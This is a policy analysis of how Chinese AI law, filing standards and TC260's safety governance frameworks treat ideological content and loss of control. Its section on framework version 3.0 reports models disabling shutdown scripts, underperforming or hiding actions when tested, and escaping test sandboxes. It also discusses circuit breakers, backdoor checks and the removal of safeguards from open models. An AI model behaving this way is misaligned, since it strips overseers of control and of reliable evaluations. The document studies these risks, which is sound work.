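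Network operators must follow a system that ranks networks by the harm a successful attack would cause, from damage to individuals at rank 1 to exceptionally severe threats to national security at rank 5. Under Article 23, they must defend against viruses and intrusions and keep network logs for at least six months. Article 27 requires emergency plans. Under Article 24, providers of network products and services must meet mandatory national standards. If they discover "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks", they must fix these immediately and inform users and regulators.

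Article 49 requires operators to stop, delete and report prohibited information that their users publish, and to keep records. Article 13 lists many forbidden uses of networks. Incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system appears near the top, and the list also includes terrorism, pornography, false information that disrupts social order, and violations of privacy.

The table separates the provisions that a developer could breach from those that only express a principle or direct the government.

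| Provision | Who must act | What it requires | Highest fine for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Law, Arts 77 and 79 | Everyone; businesses | Report threats, help the security services, cooperate with security measures | Left to other laws |
| Data Security Law, Arts 27, 29 and 30 | Data handlers | Protect data, fix leaks, assess risks to important data | 2 million yuan |
| Data Security Law, Art. 21, on core data | Handlers of core data | Follow the stricter management system | 10 million yuan |
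| Data Security Law, Art. 28 | Data handlers and developers of data technologies | Benefit society and respect ethics | None stated |
| Cybersecurity Law, Arts 23 and 27 | Network operators | Defend networks, keep logs, plan for emergencies | 10 million yuan |
| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 24 | Providers of network products and services | Fix and report security defects and other risks | 10 million yuan |
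| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 49 | Network operators | Remove and report prohibited content | 10 million yuan |
| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 20 | The state | Support AI and strengthen risk monitoring | None |

The Cybersecurity Law sets the same maximum fines for network failures and content failures, but the other sanctions differ. If an operator refuses to remove prohibited content, Article 69 allows regulators to suspend its business, close its website or app, or revoke its licence. Articles 61 and 62 provide only for warnings, correction orders, and fines on the company and its managers if an operator fails to defend a network or fix a dangerous defect. This is some evidence that lawmakers take content more seriously, but not strong evidence, because the Data Security Law allows suspension for a serious data leak, and the content rules cover fraud and pornography as well as politics.

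### The general AI law

A general AI law could settle which AI risks developers must test for. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025 and promised only to advance legislation for the "healthy development" (健康发展) of AI.

The same phrase appears in the 2026 plan of the National People's Congress Standing Committee. The plan lists 34 bills for review, 15 carried over and 19 new, and none is an AI law. AI is among the preparatory projects, along with measures against online abuse. Agencies are to research and draft these, and the committee will schedule a review if circumstances allow. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), a report on the release of this plan and the State Council's on 11 May, does not mention AI.

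Government departments have been more eager. The State Council plans to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). In July, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, also promised to speed up the AI law, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. He said people must direct the development of AI, and named its effects on the economy, jobs and income distribution as matters to address.

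On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the same agency, said China would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, together with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. The business news outlet Caixin reported this in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) and noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI. The standing committee ended its session three days later. It adopted laws on subjects such as corruption, water and Antarctica, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). It approved one measure on AI, an agreement to set up an international AI organisation.

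Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University defend the slow pace in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They argue that AI's risks vary so much by use that rules for each sector are more precise than one general law, and that courts, local laws and pilot programmes can show what works before the legislature acts. They also want to move some existing requirements, including algorithm registration and security assessments, into higher-level legislation when the time is right, to make them easier to enforce.

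The government is already following parts of this approach. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) describes a bill to revise the Road Traffic Safety Law that has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state magazine 瞭望, presents local AI laws as trial runs for future rules on AI *anquan*.

Sector rules suit risks that are confined to one sector. The transport authorities can set a braking test for a driverless car because they know what the car is for. Loss of control is harder to assign to a sector because it is a property of a general-purpose model and could occur in any of its uses. If China legislates by sector first, each ministry may reasonably assume that someone else is responsible for testing the underlying model.

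### One model under three laws

A private lab in Hangzhou might collect the genomes of 200,000 hospital patients, combine them with detailed maps, and train a model to predict where inherited diseases are common and where new clinics would do the most good. It might then release the model as an app that answers questions from the public.

When the lab collects patients' genomes, Article 43 of the Cybersecurity Law requires it to explain its purpose and obtain their consent, because a genome can identify a person and is therefore personal information. The lab must then find out which class its data belongs to under Article 21 of the Data Security Law. It would look in the catalogues for health and for natural resources, the field that includes mapping. If neither dataset is in a catalogue, the general duties in Articles 27 and 29 still apply. If either counts as important data, the lab must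 also appoint a responsible person, submit regular risk assessments and follow the rules on sending such data abroad. If the authorities treat either as core data, the stricter system applies.

A city map and a set of genomes without addresses may each be harmless, but together they could show where an ethnic group with a particular genetic weakness lives. The Data Security Law does not explain how to classify combined datasets. China regulates human genetic resources and surveying under separate rules, which may require further permits.

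When the lab trains the model, it handles data on its own network, so it must secure both the data and the network. Article 28 of the Data Security Law requires the project to benefit society and respect ethics, which a project to plan clinics should easily do. Under Article 24, the authorities may open a national security review if they think the training could affect national security, and a decision that the lab must stop is final.

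When the lab opens the app to the public, the app must meet any applicable mandatory national standards, and the lab must deal with security defects it discovers. If users can post material, the lab must remove prohibited content. Language models sometimes repeat parts of their training data, and if this one leaked a patient's genetic information that way, the lab would have to stop the leak and report it. Publishing the weights for download worldwide could also count as sending data abroad, if regulators decided that the weights were or contained important data.

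A buyer such as a power company whose network counts as critical infrastructure would need to pass another review, under Article 37 of the Cybersecurity Law, before using the model in a way that might affect national security. If it used the model without passing, it would be fined between one and ten times the purchase price.

Regulations that rank below statutes add further duties at this stage. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, notes in its 2026 overview of AI rules that recommendation algorithms able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must be registered and undergo a security assessment. The CAC has separate content rules for generative AI.

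None of the three laws requires the lab to test whether it could lose control of the model. The assessment under Article 30 of the Data Security Law covers data security, so the lab could satisfy it without checking whether anyone can switch the model off. The yearly test under Article 40 of the Cybersecurity Law applies only to operators of critical infrastructure and examines their networks.

The closest provision is Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law. If engineers noticed that the released model had learned to disable the log of its own actions, this could well count as a security defect or one of the "other risks", and the lab would then have to fix and report it. But that duty begins when the lab discovers a problem, so a lab that never looks for such behaviour has nothing to report.

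The authorities can demand a test. They could open a review under Article 24 of the Data Security Law and make approval depend on evidence that people can stop the model. The public might never learn of such a review, just as the details of the Didi case were never made public. The authorities could also write the test into a mandatory national standard, which would bind providers without a new law. The existing Chinese frameworks that deal with loss of control are voluntary.

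These gaps alone don't show that Chinese lawmakers consider loss of control unimportant. Few legislatures were discussing it when they wrote the National Security Law in 2015, or even the Data Security Law in 2021. The 2025 amendment is better evidence of their priorities, because by then the subject was familiar and the drafters were writing specifically about AI. Article 20 refers to risk in general terms and omits loss of control, but it also omits ideology and forbidden content.

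The difference arose because, when chatbots arrived, the CAC had content rules it could extend to them but no comparable rules on keeping software under human control.

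## Ideological risk in China's binding AI rules

The CAC extended its content rules to chatbots in July 2023, when it and six other central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures rank below statutes, but they bind any company that offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 4 first requires companies to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve values the Party adopted in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, harmony and patriotism.

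Developers can test a chatbot for the banned content that Article 4 lists next, though they could hardly test it for harmony. The list begins with incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, then content that endangers national security and interests, harms the nation's image or incites separatism. Terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false or harmful information follow. For developers, ideological risk is therefore the chance that a model produces something on the political part of this list. Some entries have no clear limit; for example, an accurate answer about the famine of 1959 to 1961 might count as harming the nation's image.

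Article 9 makes the company responsible as the producer of whatever its model generates. A social network has to remove a user's leaflet calling for competitive elections, but a chatbot company that generates the leaflet is responsible for having produced it. Under Article 14, the company must stop generating such content, correct the model (for example, by further training), and report the matter to the authorities. Where the statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

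The other four paragraphs of Article 4 have little to do with ideology. They cover discrimination, intellectual property and fair competition, other people's rights and health, and the service's transparency and accuracy.

### Who needs an assessment

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures do not define the phrase. The CAC had already applied it to recommendation algorithms and, as Han Kun notes, to "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated voices, faces and text.

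The phrase concerns a service's influence on the public, not the model's capabilities. Article 2 also exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A lab could therefore train a model that is very good at designing pathogens and not need an assessment under these measures if it used the model only internally.

A public chatbot cannot legally launch in China without filing, or *beian* (备案), although the Chinese term means putting something on record. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed filing by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in the previous two months. Another 955 apps and features had completed a lighter registration with local offices, which is open to products that call a model someone else has already filed. Each product must display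 its model's name and the filing or registration number.

### What the assessment measures

The measures do not set out a method for the assessment. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003, supplied one in February 2024. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, describes it as the standard for the Article 17 assessment. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took over most of the TC260 document's content and came into effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies are not legally obliged to follow. However, the standard was written to support filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that ignores it makes its own filing harder.

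Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups, which follow the five paragraphs of Article 4 in order:

- violations of core socialist values (8 risks)
- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations, such as copyright infringement (5)
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy (7)
- inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medicine (2)

The first risk on the list is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Only two of the other seven risks in its group are openly political: harm to national security, interests or image; and separatism or damage to unity and stability. The remaining five include terrorism, pornography and false information.

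The main pass marks are the same in both documents:

| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not stated | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
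| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

"Illegal and unhealthy" content here means mainly the 29 risks in the first four groups. The 5 percent limit applies to a whole source, such as a website. If a developer samples 2,000 pages of a foreign news site and finds forbidden content on 130 of them, or 6.5 percent, it can't use any of the site, including its harmless pages. If it finds 80, or 4 percent, it may use the site but must filter out the bad pages before training. The developer also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords. It should update the library every week and the question banks every month.

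The last test in the table prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing to answer. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model that declined to discuss Chinese history would fail. The answers a model gives must also pass the content test.

Political content comes first on the list but gets little extra weight in the scoring. The bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups, core socialist values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the others. These minimums add up to 450 questions on discrimination and 400 on core socialist values, of which only 150 cover the three openly political risks. The keyword library gives the first group more weight, with at least 200 words for each of its risks and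 at least 100 for each kind of discrimination.

The pass marks also apply to all the risks combined. Suppose a developer builds a refusal bank of 500 questions, 20 of them about inciting subversion, and its model answers those 20 but refuses the rest. A random draw of 300 would contain about 12 of the 20, so the model would refuse about 96 percent and normally pass. No sensible company would rely on this, because Article 4 bans such content outright and regulators can inspect the service. But the example shows that political content gets its priority more from the law and regulators' judgement than from the published scores.

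### The sentence on deception and self-replication

TC260-003 also mentions very different dangers. One sentence in its general provisions says companies should pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It says they should also focus on the risk of people using generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

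Companies do not have to test their models against this sentence, because it is in chapter 4 and TC260 requires the assessment to cover only chapters 5 to 8. Deception, self-replication and self-modification are not among the 31 risks, so the question banks do not have to include them either. A company could therefore write "conforms" beside every provision it had to assess without checking whether its model deceives its testers.

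Weapons and malware are a partial exception. A developer could reasonably include questions about nerve agents under terrorism or harm to other people's health, and its model would then have to handle them safely. But neither document requires such questions, and testing what a chatbot says about nerve agents would not measure how much it could help someone who bypassed its refusals.

The 2025 national standard omits the sentence calling for caution about deception and self-replication, and does not address either risk elsewhere. It does add regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Officials may still have cared about the omitted risks. A vague call for caution is hard to turn into a pass-or-fail test, and TC260 had by then begun to cover these risks in its separate, voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. Either way, the filing assessment covers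 what a model says and how its developer handled the data, but not whether the model would resist control.

### Enforcement in 2026

The CAC's largest recent effort was a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI, announced on 30 April 2026. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, violations of minors' rights and distortions of classic literature among the targets, along with "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic or harmful values. Officials also checked whether large models were registered and had proper safety reviews.

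A 24 September column in Guangming Daily, a Party newspaper, reported that more than 5.61 million items were removed and 49,000 accounts penalised in the campaign's second phase. These figures exclude the first phase, for which the CAC reported more than 6 million items and 26,000 accounts in July.

| | First phase (reported July 2026) | Second phase (reported September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak filters, poisoned training data, missing labels | False information, vulgarity, impersonation, harm to minors, bot accounts |
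| Items removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Sites, apps and similar products | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |

Together, the two phases removed more than 11.6 million items. In the first phase, the CAC also took down nine open-source datasets. It dealt with considerably more products than in the previous year's campaign, which had dealt with just over 3,500 by June 2025, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). Part of the increase may reflect growth in the number of AI products available.

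None of the seven types of case in the CAC's September statement is openly political. They include vulgar remakes of *Journey to the West*, invented disaster footage, fake videos of celebrities kissing, disturbing cartoons for children, and chatbot characters with pornographic profiles. These cases are weak evidence of how much political content the CAC removed, because officials chose them as public warnings, had little reason to publicize forbidden political claims, and gave no breakdown of the 5.61 million items. Most of the cases also concern what people posted on social media, not what a filed chatbot said to its users. In the same statement, the CAC credits the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie with screening their training data and strictly limiting forbidden output, so much of the political control happens before there is any content to remove.

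Penalties for companies can be mild. In April 2026, regulators punished three platforms for failing to label AI-generated content, using measures that included inquiries, correction orders and warnings, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

### Information control or consumer protection

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argues that these standards build the Party's control of information into the meaning of "AI safety". He was responding to a growing belief among Western researchers and developers that China worries about the same AI risks they do. Ten of the seventeen Chinese companies that signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standards. Colville concludes that the companies probably understood "safety" in their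 pledge largely as the standards define it, with political security first.

His best evidence is a set of sample test questions. One of the main bodies behind the standard helped write them, and their makers marketed them as a supplement to it. In the questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism or extremism. These interpretations are much broader than the wording of the 31 risks. But the questions are not part of the standard, and a company could write narrower ones and still comply.

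Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and instead praised the government's efforts, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some and also praised those efforts. A handful of questions can show that approved models follow the Party's line on Xinjiang, but not that the standard is the cause, since Chinese companies had to censor political content long before the standard existed.

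Colville accepts that the standards also protect users, and these protections are substantive. The Interim Measures forbid companies to collect unnecessary personal information and require them to handle requests to see or delete personal information and to keep minors from becoming addicted. Under the national standard, users must be able to stop a company from training on their conversations, in no more than four clicks if the control is in a menu. Guardians must be able to limit a child's use, and companies may not sell minors services unsuited to their legal capacity. Services for medicine, counselling or finance need safeguards that match the risk.

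Assessors test many of these protections, and they check personal information more strictly than political content. A sample of training data can pass the manual content check with up to 4 percent forbidden material, but every sampled item that contains personal information must be covered by the person's consent or another legal basis. Meeting the privacy requirement is close to impossible for a model trained on billions of web pages, and CSET's translators doubt that China can enforce the stricter requirements while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

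In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) take a view of the binding rules close to Colville's, although he criticises their more hopeful writing on China and AI safety. They call control of politically sensitive content the "core driver" of these rules and treat privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs as supplementary. The trigger for an assessment, a service's power to sway opinion, supports their view. If lawmakers had cared most about privacy, they would more naturally have tied the assessment to the amount of personal data a service holds.

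The privacy rules also restrain companies far more than they restrain the state. A company may not illegally pass a user's conversations to an advertiser, but Article 14 requires it to keep records and report to the authorities when it finds someone using its service for illegal activities, which in China include inciting subversion. TC260-003 called for companies to take measures such as suspending a user who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company set the threshold.

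## Loss of control in Chinese technical frameworks

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary catalogue of AI risks and remedies, covers deception and self-replication, which the 2025 chatbot standard omits. The committee published version 1.0 in September 2024 and has issued a new version each September since. Version 1.0 lists AI escaping human control as the last risk. By version 3.0, preventing loss of control is one of five governing principles, and the framework describes models that have already resisted being shut down. Companies still don't have to test for loss of control before they launch a chatbot.

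### Version 1.0: the last of 26 risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides 26 risks into two classes. Inherent risks, such as biased training data or a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, come from the technology itself. Application risks come from how people use AI and are grouped into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The framework lists "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and childbearing.

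The one-sentence entry covers AI that acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. Testers can check whether a model copies itself, but they have no accepted test for self-awareness. A model would not need self-awareness to be dangerous, just as computer viruses spread without it.

A table at the end of the document matches each risk with technical countermeasures. The only one for uncontrollable AI is that systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. This could help a power company shut down a faulty AI system, but would do little about a model that escaped from a lab during training, since a lab is not obviously a key sector. TC260 lists the same measure against AI's disruption of the traditional social order, so the measure is very unlikely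 to be aimed mainly at escaping models.

Another proposal in version 1.0 might have done more. TC260 wanted the authorities to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, and to require that they be protected throughout their life cycle. Unlike the filing rule for chatbots, this would cover powerful models that had no influence on public opinion. The committee did not specify the threshold.

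The phrase "loss of control" also appears under a different risk in version 1.0, where it means that a self-driving car or a diagnostic system malfunctions after misuse or an attack. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of AI loss of control (失控, *shikong*) in Chinese writing. The glossary distinguishes a machine that no longer follows its rules or people's wishes from people who can no longer operate and manage it. A delivery robot that drives into a wall is out of control in the first sense but not the second, because its owner can still pick it up and remove the battery. The frequency of *shikong* in a Chinese text is therefore a poor measure of its authors' concern about AI that people cannot stop.

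### Version 2.0: derivative risks and circuit breakers

TC260 published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The main structural change was the addition of a third class, derivative risks, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes as the wider effects on society and the environment when people adopt AI on a large scale. A translation model inventing a sentence is an inherent risk, a fraudster using the model to write to victims abroad is an application risk, and translators losing their jobs is a derivative risk. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, also lists AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control as a derivative risk.

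TC260 also made preventing loss of control a governing principle and called for more agreement on a joint response to the risk, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). Sheehan and Singer report that a new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, which developers should build into the critical stages of an AI system so that people make the final decision. For extreme situations, TC260 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control".

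A circuit breaker would presumably stop a system automatically when it crossed a set limit, for example when an agent tried to open an unauthorized network connection. One-click control would let an operator stop it with a single command. Both are much more concrete than the emergency controls in version 1.0, but they work only if the AI system cannot disable them.

The 2025 text also has a passage on "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. In this sense, loss of control means that people fail to keep dangerous knowledge from terrorists, even though the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks. TC260 proposes excluding sensitive material on such weapons from training data, as it did in 2024. Sheehan and Singer think the passage may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training modern AI models inevitably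 involves knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 of the framework had brought existential risks from AI into policy considerations, and counted this among its most important updates. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called it a "major leap" that the core aim was now to keep the technology under human control. In a commentary on the CAC's website, he described the framework's bottom line as national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Both men were explaining a government document to the public, so their praise is weak evidence that officials share their priorities, but the CAC did choose to publish a commentary that listed human survival alongside national security.

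Sheehan and Singer are more cautious about priorities. They ask how the Party ranks the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, and expect content controls to remain the top priority. But they read the new material on open-source models, weapons and loss of control as an attempt to think ahead about large-scale harm. They also suggest that the Party might have its own reason to care about loss of control, because an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's. If officials see it this way, they do not have to choose between political security and frontier safety, at least on loss of control.

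### Version 3.0: models that resist their operators

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice, names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC among the institutions that worked on it under the CAC's guidance.

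The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It also describes a trend towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves and each improvement speeds up the next. It says the possibility that the technology will develop at a speed and in a direction that people can no longer foresee or control deserves "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕). The Chinese text states that the trend towards self-improvement has already appeared (已显现出), which is firmer than the "may show" in the summary given by *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). This newspaper column connects the framework's warning with recent cases of AI agents escaping from test environments and breaching other systems.

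The list of interests to protect has also grown. In 2024, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights. The 2026 text adds human survival and development (人类生存发展) directly after national security. It does not rank these interests, and the sentence creates no duty that a company could breach. But an official who wants to act on loss of control can now cite a text published under the CAC's guidance without having to show a threat to the state.

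The framework also calls for research on shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. But the same paragraph calls promoting AI innovation the "primary task" (第一要务), much as the 2024 text gave it priority. The warnings have become more serious, but the stated balance between development and security has not changed.

Under its fifth principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. Xi used similar words in a July 2026 speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The only specific danger TC260 names under this principle is that AI agents may behave in uncontrolled ways.

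The most important change is that TC260 now lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期) among the inherent risks of models, alongside hallucinations, unreliable safety mechanisms and attacks through malicious instructions. To complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safeguards. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. Self-awareness, which nobody knows how to test for, does not appear in this entry.

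A box beside the entry describes three kinds of reported behaviour:

- After users told them to shut down, some models kept working on their tasks, for example by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models that recognised a test deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, in order to get a better evaluation.
- To raise their test scores, models used flaws in the test environment to break out of isolation and enter real outside systems.

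The drafters attribute these cases to industry reports. They do not name the models or say how often the behaviour occurred, so the box cannot replace published Chinese test results. However, they treat the behaviour as a present problem. They write that more autonomous models may evade human intervention, which makes the models harder to control, interrupt and reliably evaluate. A model that can edit its shutdown script could defeat the one-click control of the 2025 framework, unless its developer kept the control on a separate system.

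In the application class, TC260 also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may exceed its rules, form an intention to attack and carry out a cyberattack by itself. In severe cases, this could cause widespread damage without warning. The introduction to the list still gives AI that escapes human control as an example of derivative risk, so loss of control now appears in all three classes. Dividing the subject this way makes it easier to assign the work. A developer can train a model not to disable its shutdown script, while a company that deploys an agent can limit its permissions. Neither can do much alone about AI development that outpaces human understanding.

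Open-source models make it harder to keep AI under control. TC260 notes that users can remove, weaken or bypass the models' safety mechanisms, and that no one can update every copy at once. If a dangerous flaw appeared in a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, its developer could publish a corrected version but could not withdraw the old one. The weakness of closed models is that outsiders cannot easily inspect the company's safeguards.

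The framework proposes to address these risks through more management. One appendix, a risk management framework for AI agents, takes up about nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese version. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. TC260's principles do not include stopping the development of a model that people might be unable to control.

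### Ideological and cognitive risks in the same documents

Ideological security is less prominent in the frameworks than in the binding rules. Version 1.0 mentions it once, under information content, among the things that false or harmful AI output may threaten, along with lives, property and national security. TC260 separately lists two "cognitive" risks, which concern what people believe and how they think. The one related to ideological security is cognitive warfare, the use of AI to spread fake news or extremist material, interfere in other countries and shape public values, for instance through social media bots. The other is the "information cocoon", in which personalised services show people only what suits their habits and preferences.

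The full English text of version 1.0 allows a direct comparison with frontier risks:

| Risk in version 1.0 | Position among 26 | Approximate length | Technical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, including threats to ideological security | 14th | 55 words | 1 |
| Misuse for weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons | 21st | 65 words | 2 |
| Cognitive warfare | 23rd | 60 words | 3 |
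| AI becoming uncontrollable | 26th | 30 words | 1 |

A risk's position in the list is weak evidence of its priority, because TC260 arranged the risks by type. If the order were a ranking, weapons of mass destruction would matter less than employees pasting company secrets into a chatbot. The length of the text on each risk and the countermeasures proposed for it are slightly better evidence. By these measures, loss of control received the least attention of the four risks in 2024, while weapons received about as much as cognitive warfare. This does not fit a simple ranking with ideological risks first and all frontier risks last.

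The number of countermeasures is also misleading if one ignores existing law. For harmful content, TC260 names only a mechanism to stop others from interfering with a running model, but chatbot companies already had to follow the content rules in the Interim Measures. For cognitive warfare, TC260 adds checks on untruthful output, limits on profiling users and research into detecting AI-generated content. No comparable rules supported the single measure against uncontrollable AI.

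Sheehan and Singer still found an "unwavering focus" on information content in version 2.0. In version 3.0, TC260's list of inherent risks does not name ideology. It refers instead to "illegal information" (违法信息) that a model may produce after an attack or because of poor training data, a phrase that includes forbidden political content. The entry on unexpected behaviour has a box of examples, but the entries on illegal output do not. So at least in its account of what can go wrong inside a model, TC260 now gives more space to models that resist their operators than to models that produce forbidden content.

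Official publicity for version 3.0 had a different emphasis. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media explainer, covers risk grading, testing, content recognition and companies' duties, but does not mention AI escaping human control. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre says in it that China still needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. One explainer is not enough to establish the CAC's priorities, but it suggests that a company learning about the framework from the news would hear more about familiar compliance work than about shutdown resistance.

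### How the grading works

TC260 introduced risk grading in version 2.0 so that safeguards could match the danger. The grade depends on where people use the system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. SESEC translates the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 keeps the three grading factors.

A draft national standard sets out a procedure for grading the risks of AI applications. TC260 published it for comment on 15 July 2026, according to China Briefing, a publication of the advisory firm Dezan Shira & Associates. Developers and operators first classify an application by its setting, task and capabilities, including how autonomous it is. They then judge how likely and how severe each risk is. The overall grade is the strictest level that applies, so good results on most risks cannot offset a bad result on one.

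An AI agent that runs the trains on a city's metro shows how this might work. The setting is public transport, and the task is autonomous control, because the agent sets speeds and intervals itself and dispatchers step in only after an alarm. It can plan for hours ahead without approval. About three million passengers a day depend on it, which makes any failure more severe. The assessors might judge its risks as follows:

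| Risk | Probability | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes wrong platform announcements | High | Minor delays | Low |
| An intruder stops the trains for a day | Moderate | Serious disruption | Considerable |
| The agent misreads a signal and two trains collide | Low | Many deaths | Major |

The whole application would be graded "major" because of the possible collision, even though the agent rarely makes a dangerous mistake. If the operator required a dispatcher to approve every change of speed, the task would be closer to decision support. The assessors might then lower the collision risk to "considerable", which would lower the overall grade. If a higher grade brings stricter duties, companies therefore have a reason to keep people involved.

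Grading works less well for a lab's internal research agent. Suppose an agent with access to a large computing cluster writes training code for a lab's next model. Only forty researchers use the agent, and it serves no particular sector, so it looks harmless in setting and scale. Its intelligence and autonomy would raise its assessed risk, but the draft covers AI applications, and the lab could argue that an internal experiment isn't one.

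Even if the lab did grade the agent, the result would depend on a probability that nobody can measure well. The harm could be extreme, so an assessor who thought an escape plausible would choose a high level, while one who thought it nearly impossible might choose a low one. A clean test result would be only limited evidence that the agent was safe, because TC260 itself reports that some models hide their abilities when they detect a test. Train collisions are easier to grade because engineers have records of past accidents and can measure how often signals fail.

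### From guidance to standards

None of the three versions is law, so a company can ignore the warning about shutdown resistance without breaking any rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists version 2.0 among frameworks that offer non-binding guidance.

The framework can still affect companies indirectly. In an interview with state television, reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law compares version 3.0 to a ruler (尺子) that regulators can use to measure companies. China Daily's English excerpts, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), use the weaker word "benchmark". Wen also thinks companies that follow the guidance will win users' trust more easily.

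Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary AI risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. They also argue that TC260 writes mainly for Chinese regulators and developers. TC260 provides an English translation and cites China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but it released the document at a domestic event and soon began writing standards based on it. If they are right, the passages on loss of control serve more than a diplomatic purpose.

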